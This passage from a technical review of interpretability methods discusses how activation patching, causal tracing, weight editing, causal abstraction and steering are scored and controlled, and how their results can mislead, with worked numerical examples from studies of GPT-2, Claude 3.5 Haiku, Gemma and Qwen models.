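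Geography settles that the answer should be "Seattle". It doesn't settle that the recall should happen at layer 15, and for this claim Meng and colleagues had no reference outside the model. They tried to confirm the location by editing it. Their method, ROME, treats one MLP weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when given a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it finds the key $k_*$ that the layer produces for "Space Needle" and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then makes a small change to $W$ so that

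$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

The edits worked very well. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce. They traced each fact, then edited it separately at nine layers. If editing works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact.

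Causal tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those last figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much more, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing contributed most clearly when the edit had to recover the true answer from a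 noisy prompt, the task most like tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

The result shows that the strongest trace need not mark the best place to edit, and that a successful edit does not confirm the trace. It does not refute the tracing measurements. Tracing finds where information about the subject becomes available in a normal run, while editing finds where a change can override the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can correct an error that arose at another. Vonich and Hakim met the same difficulty in GraphCast, where adjusting the weights reduced the forecast error about as much as adjusting the starting state.

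Later work supports this reading. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best edit at each location and found a case where edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the full model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one model, LLaDA, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98. In another, Dream, it was only 0.33, because editing kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it was measured across layers, not individual facts.

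### The circuit that picks the right name

Wang and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small, from the names in the prompt to the choice of "Mary". They looked for a circuit, a set of components that can still do the task after ablation removes the information in all the others. They built the prompts from 15 templates, so they knew the right name for each one. They also knew that a simple procedure could find it by identifying the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains, but the network did not necessarily work this way.

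Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backward from the output. For each of the model's 144 heads, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three random names. Doing this to any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly lowered the logit difference. These "name movers" read mostly from "Mary" and copy what they read. When the researchers simulated one of them reading an arbitrary name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

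Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers read from "Mary" instead of "John". Path patching into the part of a name mover that determines where it reads pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8. When all four were patched, the name movers read more from "John". These four heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated "John". By changing position and name separately, the researchers showed that much of the signal the four heads pass on is the position of the first "John", not the name itself.

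The full circuit has 26 heads. With everything outside it ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in the complete model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally contribute little, took over. That ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, yet a deliberate search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient for the task but doesn't fully explain how the model does it.

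The most persuasive test changed the model's input. If the model picks "Mary" by detecting that "John" is repeated, then repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't responsible. The test has a known right answer, and Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict in advance how the model would fail. They concede that someone could have found the same weakness without the circuit.

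### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied feature interventions to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the MLPs' computation with a few active features out of 30 million.

In one test, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They then suppressed features associated with Texas and activated features associated with California that they had found in a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is a much more specific effect than just making the model answer incorrectly, because only a representation of the state should lead from one capital to the other. However,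 Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that a small Llama model often answers two-step questions correctly with no detectable trace of the middle step.

In the best-known test, a model completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, before the model had begun the second line. They report having expected, roughly, that the model would choose each word as it came and find a rhyme only at the end.

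When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote lines that built up to "habit" instead, with different words in the middle. Next they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", intervening at one token of the prompt at a time. This affected the final word only when they intervened at the newline. In 25 other poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

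The experimenters chose "green" as the target ending. No rule of poetry makes it correct, and in most of these poems it doesn't rhyme. The experimenters could predict that a plan, unlike a last-minute choice, would also change the words before the ending, and those words did change. One published sample for the "rabbit" feature ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

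Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as a biased sample of successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder failed to capture such features in the rest or because the model doesn't always plan. They also warn that some of an intervention's effects on other features follow automatically from how they applied it, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's actual output.

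### Rhymes in open models

Only Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but several groups have tried it on models with public weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 of these models from one rhyme family to another, for example from words that rhyme with "sick" to words that rhyme with "pain". At a single token, they added the difference between the two families' average activations, multiplied by 1.5. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

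Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning by itself, because it would also affect a model that looked back for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words in between. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. The model completed steered lines with a word from the new rhyme family about as often as it completed ordinary lines with a word from their own, so steering had also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

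*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar check with sparse features in Qwen3 models. Steering changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the information at the newline. A probe could read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they studied. They then replaced the newline's activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme to the donor's in up to 63% of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line worked throughout. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, but the difference between the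 models is far larger than that uncertainty.

Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single attention head had no measurable effect, but patching five heads together did. Isolating the route from the last word through these heads to the newline recovered 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the position test on four small open models and found an equally sharp effect at a different position. Injecting a feature for another rhyme word had its effect at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, in all 247 cases with a clear effect. Injecting a word's feature there can raise that word's probability without involving a plan. Random features also acted most strongly at this position, though much more weakly. Jacopin then replaced the newline's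 entire residual stream, at every layer, with that from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch.

Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the result for Claude, which is a much larger model. But it does show that an effect confined to one token is poor evidence of planning unless that token comes well before the word it affects.

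### When a model forms its confidence

In another recent study with unusually good controls, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked how confident it was. The model might assess the answer only when asked, or it might already have done so while processing the answer. Activations at the newline directly after the answer can distinguish these possibilities. In this type of transformer, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at that newline cannot depend on the request that follows.

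Kumaran and colleagues tested the newline in several ways, using the next token as a control:

| Intervention | Effect at the newline | Effect at the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Confidence rises or falls | None |
| Hide the answer, then restore one activation | Partial recovery | Almost none |
| Replace the activation with its average | Partial disruption | None |
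| Swap in an activation from a question with different confidence | Confidence moves towards the donor's | None |

As a further control, the researchers swapped activations between questions with the same confidence, because inserting an activation from any other question might disturb the model. Swaps between questions with different confidence levels moved the stated confidence toward the donor's level by more than these control swaps did. The interventions also changed the activations by no more than they naturally vary from question to question. A probe could also read confidence from the control token, but intervening there had no effect.

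Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. With a shortened prompt, blocking the final token's attention to the newline changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for the control token. Blocking its attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The final token therefore gets some information from the newline, but most ratings did not change, so much of the information must travel by other routes.

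The swap can't fully separate the effect of confidence from that of familiarity. Questions that the model answers confidently probably also concern more familiar people and places, and the activation at the newline might encode that familiarity, which later layers convert into a rating. Swapping activations between questions matched for familiarity but not for confidence would help separate the two. Kumaran and colleagues could predict the direction in which a swap should move the rating, but not how far. The answer key for the trivia questions can't be used to work out the expected size of the change, because it doesn't show how confident the model should be after a swap.

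## How success is scored when no correct response is known

When no correct response is known, researchers who study language models score an intervention against a substitute: another run of the same model, an algorithm they think the model follows, the label they have given to a direction, or a control intervention that should have little effect. These comparisons test whether the result agrees with the model's own behaviour or with the researcher's hypothesis. Testing whether the model is right about the world requires a further check, such as comparison with an answer key.

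### Recovering the donor's answer

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of restoring one activation from a clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" during a corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in". If $\Delta$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the recovery fraction is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

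Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then $R = 6/8 = 0.75$. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean result scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range. Wong and colleagues, who used only the logit of the right answer, found scores as low as −0.28 and others above 1.

One can calculate the same fraction from the probability of "Paris", but the result is often different. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the two versions would compare as follows:

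| $\Delta$ after the patch | Probability of "Paris" | $R$ from $\Delta$ | $R$ from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. Each component adds to the residual stream, so it contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, but its effect on the probability depends on what the other components have already contributed.

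The choice matters in practice. Zhang and Nanda re-examined the claim by Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. They divided the total effect of patching there by the total effect at the middle tokens of the name:

| Corruption of the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
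| Add random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters more than four times as much as the middle ones, or somewhat less, depending on the method. Noise also produced a clear peak around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than the one after a swap, which hardly stood out.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between Mary and John. The name movers normally direct 58% of their attention to the correct name, but with noise on the repeated name, they split it almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the heads that determine where the name movers attend gave a recovery fraction of 1.04 after a name swap, but only 0.49 after noise. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak, but Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss results based on noise. The results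 also depend on which token is corrupted, since corrupting the repeated name missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every method.

Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. After a name swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching a head that works against the right name could lower it by 0.03 at most. One such head scored −0.022, which was too close to the average score to meet Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold. The same head was detected when scored by logit difference, which has no lower limit.

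But the logit difference can improve under a patch that carries no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so indiscriminate damage to the model lowers that answer's logit most. In the example above, damage that left the two logits equal would raise $\Delta$ from −4 to 0 and score 0.5. The probability of "Paris" would show that the patch had failed, because it would be close to zero in a model choosing almost evenly among tens of thousands of tokens.

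It's also unclear how much recovery is enough. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in models that accept both speech and text. They kept the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8 on a measure of this kind, which contained 20% of the components in one model and 10% in another. A cut-off of 0.9 would have given larger circuits. Single patches can also miss interactions between components, as Kadu and colleagues show for idealised networks.

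A patch can get a perfect score even when the clean answer is false. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia on the clean prompt, a patch that fully restores that answer has a recovery fraction of 1.

### Predicting a new answer from an algorithm

Copying all of the donor run's activations would always restore the donor's answer, so recovery alone is weak evidence of how the model reached it. A more demanding test is to predict an answer that neither run gives. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$ and then adds $z$.

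Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), with the sum 6, and the donor input (4, 5, 6), with the sum 15. If some set of activations holds $x + y$, copying it from the donor run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses about what the activations hold make their own predictions:

| Quantity held | Prediction with donor (4, 5, 6) | Prediction with donor (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
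| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |

The original pair cannot distinguish $x + y$ from $y + z$ because each of the three numbers rises by 3, so experimenters have to test many pairs.

If the network and the algorithm respond alike to all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: a simpler description that stays correct under intervention. Formally,

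$$\tau\big(N_I(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big),$$

where $N_I$ is the network under an intervention $I$, $A$ is the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's variables. It should make no difference whether one intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates first and intervenes on the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe patching, causal tracing and steering in these terms as well.

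Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The accuracy expected by chance depends on the task. If the task is to add three numbers from 1 to 10, there are 28 possible sums and few swaps match by chance, but with yes-or-no answers about half do.

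### Searching for the variable

The hypothesised variable may be spread across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the small example of a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network outputs "true" when the values of its two neurons add up to more than 1.8.

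| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 |

Copying the first input's value from the second row into the first should change the output to "true". Copying neuron 1's activation gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false", because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of activations by 20° separates the inputs, and copying in the rotated coordinates gives 1.88, which is "true", as predicted.

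Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, $k$.
2. Rotate the activations of the base and donor runs with the same matrix $\mathbf{R}$.
3. Replace the first $k$ rotated numbers in the base run with the donor's, and rotate back.
4. Finish the run and compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction.
5. Adjust $\mathbf{R}$ by gradient descent to improve the match, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

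The edited activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \mathbf{R}_k^T \mathbf{R}_k\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\mathbf{R}_k$ is the first $k$ rows of $\mathbf{R}$.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version, which also learns $k$, to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The instruction was to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

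| Intermediate variable | Best accuracy under swaps | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Two variables, one for each limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored together | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. The large gap in scores between the upper and lower halves of the table supports this over the other two algorithms. The scores are less useful for choosing between the top two, since the first hypothesis specifies only one variable and so has fewer ways to fail. The result also held for new inputs. A rotation found with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. Changing the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False" hardly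 lowered the score.

A hypothesis can get a perfect score and still be wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found dimensions in the model that matched a variable for "the first word implies the second" with an accuracy of 1.00. But when they searched within those dimensions, they could separate out the identity of each word with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the model had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. In another network, which compared pairs of objects for equality, the same check scored about 0.5, so that network seemed to represent the relation.

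The addition task has an even simpler false positive. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum scored perfectly at all 12 layers, including the early ones, where the three numbers were still separate. This happened because swapping everything relevant to the answer produces the donor's sum whether or not the network has computed it yet. In the middle layers, the more informative hypotheses about partial sums matched the results of only some swaps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines whether causal abstraction is enough to explain a network.

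An algorithm can describe a network correctly and still be the wrong algorithm for the task. If a network always ignored the third number in a sum, the hypothesis "add the first two" would score 1. One can easily check whether an algorithm gives the right answers for sums and prices, but nobody has an equivalent check for a hypothesis about how a model forms its confidence.

### Moving the output as the label suggests

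Steering experiments usually have a weaker standard. The researcher labels a direction and counts the intervention as successful if the output changes to match the label, although the label doesn't determine how large the change should be or what else should change.

Benchmarks for steering also score side effects. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model graded each steered answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. *AxBench* combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, so an answer that contained the concept but got zero for fluency or for following the instruction scored zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods, and sparse autoencoder features were not competitive. A good score still wouldn't confirm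 that a direction's label is correct, since a direction that only makes a few associated words more likely could also score well.

A label becomes easier to test if it also predicts where an intervention should have no effect. Wong and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They then changed an activation $r$ only along the probe's direction $w$ (a vector of length 1), giving it the value from a clean run:

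$$r' = r_{\text{corrupted}} + \big(w^T r_{\text{clean}} - w^T r_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\,w.$$

In one experiment, Wong and colleagues used a corrupted prompt that had the same options under different letters. The recovery fraction in Llama-3.2-3B was 0.87 when they matched options by letter and −0.01 when they matched them by content. The contrast was similar but weaker in Qwen3-8B, at 0.45 and 0.05. They interpret this as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter, but the same pattern would be expected if the direction marked an option as correct. If "white" is the right answer, it is right under any letter, so copying the value from one "white" to the other should change nothing, while copying between options with the same letter would mark a wrong option as correct.

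A direction could still pass the test with the wrong label. The experimenters used questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", where the correct option is the only one already mentioned. A direction that represented "already mentioned" would produce the same results on these questions. Wong and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on school science questions, in which the correct answer is less likely to appear in the question.

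### Controls

A control estimates how much of an effect would have appeared anyway. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used a placebo patch to test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning written out before it. They ran each question with and without the reasoning. They then replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer, $D_r$. As a placebo, they patched the same number of random tokens outside the reasoning and averaged the drop over several draws, $D_c$. Their index is

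$$\frac{\max(0,\, D_r - D_c)}{D_r + D_c},$$

with safeguards for very small drops. If the drops are 0.9 and 0.3, the index is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if they are 0.009 and 0.003, so it measures how specific the effect is to the reasoning, not how large it is.

On 20 questions from a reasoning benchmark, the average index over all layers was 0.08 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.007 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but has no special training in reasoning. For Qwen3-4B it was zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that a model may have used the reasoning even if the index is low at one layer, because earlier layers may already have copied the relevant information to other tokens.

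A high index isn't conclusive either, because the placebo patch has no effect. It replaces activations over the question, which comes first and is the same in both prompts. Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so the replacements are identical to the originals. Patching the reasoning tokens, however, inserts activations from a different text. A model whose output is disrupted by any unfamiliar activation could therefore get a positive index without using the reasoning. A better placebo would patch the reasoning tokens with activations from a reworded version of the same reasoning.

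Random directions have a similar limitation when the real direction comes from a search. In Alpaca, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53 at one location. This rules out luck, but the search could adjust 16.8 million numbers in the learned rotation and none in the random one. To control for the search itself, Wu and colleagues repeated it on an untrained network of the same design. Accuracy reached 69%, about the same as always giving the more common answer, and fell to 0% when they changed the inputs or instructions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also found that the search could raise the accuracy of small untrained networks if their hidden layers were much larger than their inputs. Testing a rotation on new kinds of input is therefore as important as comparing it with a random one.

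Comparisons between circuits also need a chance level. Two random circuits that each contain 20% of a model's components share on average 4% of all components and together cover 36%, so their overlap is about 0.11 (4% divided by 36%). Cho and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes.

Researchers also need to check that an intervention leaves other abilities intact. Cho and colleagues gave their models a recorded statement and a written one that contradicted it, then asked a question with two possible answers. The models tended to follow the text. Copying audio activations from late layers into earlier ones raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%, close to the 50% they used as a balanced reference. But a model that guessed would also score 50%. When Cho and colleagues removed both the text and the audio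 circuit from Qwen2-Audio, it followed the recording in 45% to 55% of cases, depending on the task. Playing the recording without contradictory text would show whether the model can still answer from the audio.

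## How a successful intervention can mislead

A patch can change the answer exactly as predicted and outperform its controls, even though the model normally reaches that answer another way. Removing a component can also mislead, because it may have no effect even when the component matters. In most of these cases, researchers can expose the problem with a further experiment.

### Combinations that nobody tested

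Researchers usually patch one component at a time and then assemble the measured effects into an account of the circuit. To see what this can miss, suppose that head B copies the output of head A, and that A normally outputs 0. Call their outputs $a$ and $b$, and consider two hypotheses about how they determine the logit difference $y$:

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y = a + b$ | $y = a + b + a(b - a)$ |
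|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The extra term $a(b - a)$ is always zero when only one head is patched. If A is patched, B copies the new value and $b - a$ stays at zero, and if B is patched, $a$ stays at zero. The term can be nonzero only when the experimenter controls both heads. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse B's measured effect. Raising B from 0 to 2 adds 2 to $y$ while A is normal, but when A is 1, the same change adds 2 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second.

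Kadu and colleagues show that, in general, if B responds to A as $b = ma + c$ and A's normal output is $a_0$, single patches cannot detect the term $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ or any multiple of it. A cubic formula in two outputs has 10 coefficients, and single patches fix only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, they fix 16 out of 56, leaving 71% undetermined. The emulator that learned $x_1' = 2x_1$ had the same problem, because the relation between its two variables always held in its training data.

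Connections in a real transformer are not exactly linear, which makes interactions easier to detect by patching one site. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, no cubic term was completely invisible to single patches. But the term that the formula predicts was still hard to detect with them. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when Kadu and colleagues patched both sites than when they patched one. This ratio compares how easily the two experiments would detect the interaction if the network had it, but doesn't show that the network has it.

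To find out, they ran the missing combinations on the circuit that chooses between Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when an earlier head has output $u$ and a name mover has output $v$, with 0 standing for each head's normal output. The change in the name mover's effect is

$$T = \big[Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0)\big] - \big[Y(0, v) - Y(0, 0)\big].$$

In the table above, $T$ is 0 for the first hypothesis and 2 for the second. In GPT-2 small, its root mean square over 256 combinations was only 0.007 logits in the median run, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest value in a run was typically 17% of that effect. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts stayed within both of its limits in all eight sentence templates, although one limit was more than ten times the original result.

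So the single-patch measurements seem to have been a good guide here, except that the design leaves out one large effect. The earlier heads are known to work by changing where the name mover reads, and hence what it outputs. Because the experimenters forced the name mover's output, they tested only how the two outputs combine afterwards. They also could not establish whether these heads interact more than unrelated heads do, since most of the values for the unrelated heads were too close to numerical noise.

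Fitting a formula to the single patches could not replace the extra runs. A cubic formula fitted this way missed the measured values of $T$ by 7.45 logits in the median run, compared with 0.010 for assuming that $T$ was always zero.

### Routes that the model doesn't normally use

Methods that search for a direction to patch can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that patching a direction succeeds only if its value differs between the base and donor prompts and changing that value can affect the output. An optimiser can meet both conditions by adding together a direction that differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output and an unrelated one that could influence the output but is dormant, meaning that it normally has the same value on every prompt.

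Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero in unpatched runs, so the signal travels through $h_3$. Patching from a donor run with $x = 5$ into a base run with $x = 1$, along the diagonal $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the donor's answer, even though the patch left $h_3$ unchanged. The patch worked because it used the difference in $h_1$ to change $h_2$. Copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full from the donor leaves the output at 1.

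Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction to swap, to look for the signal that determines which of the two names the name movers attend to. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, as a percentage of its original size. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

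| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without the part that later weights ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, replacing the activation along one direction out of 3,072 dimensions had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right name. Most of the effect disappeared without the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. Those weights ignore at least three quarters of the MLP's dimensions, so an optimiser has many ways to construct such a direction. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that the MLP instead carries the signal twice, in two directions that cancel, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair. They also show that a small weight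 edit can work through a dormant route, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them.

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard these directions as a normal part of how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because in the small network it rejects $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction everyone agrees is the real one. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this raises the output only to 1.8.

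This objection holds only if the shortened direction keeps its new length. A patch along a direction requires that direction to have length 1, so it must be rescaled to $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The hidden numbers are then $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the real direction passes. But the misleading diagonal leaves the same remainder and also passes. With a single output, the test can't distinguish the two directions, so this small network doesn't settle the argument.

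Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the experiments. The learned MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They got about the same figure in the MLP, but 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three components that each shift the logit difference by half would together change the answer. The reply's second point is that, in an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could pass the test by encoding only "return the donor's answer".

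The two groups largely agree about the measurements but disagree about what a direction is supposed to explain. The dormant route doesn't undermine the claim that someone can control GPT-2 through this direction, but the −8% for the whole activation is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally passes the position of a name through this MLP.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) turned that comparison into a general check. Copying the whole activation involves no learning, so its effect comes from the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the small network, the diagonal $(1, 1, 0)$ raises the output by 4 and the perpendicular diagonal $(1, -1, 0)$ lowers it by 4, so copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves the output unchanged. A learned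 direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the directions it leaves out have an opposing effect.

When all prompts share one direction that the output reads, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the average difference between donor and base activations. At 0° the ratio is 1, and at 80° it is 3.4. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, distributed alignment search found a direction in the last activation before the output with 3.0 times the effect of changing the entire input. Its usual training objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the donor's answer. Across 14 models, most of this excess vanished when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead.

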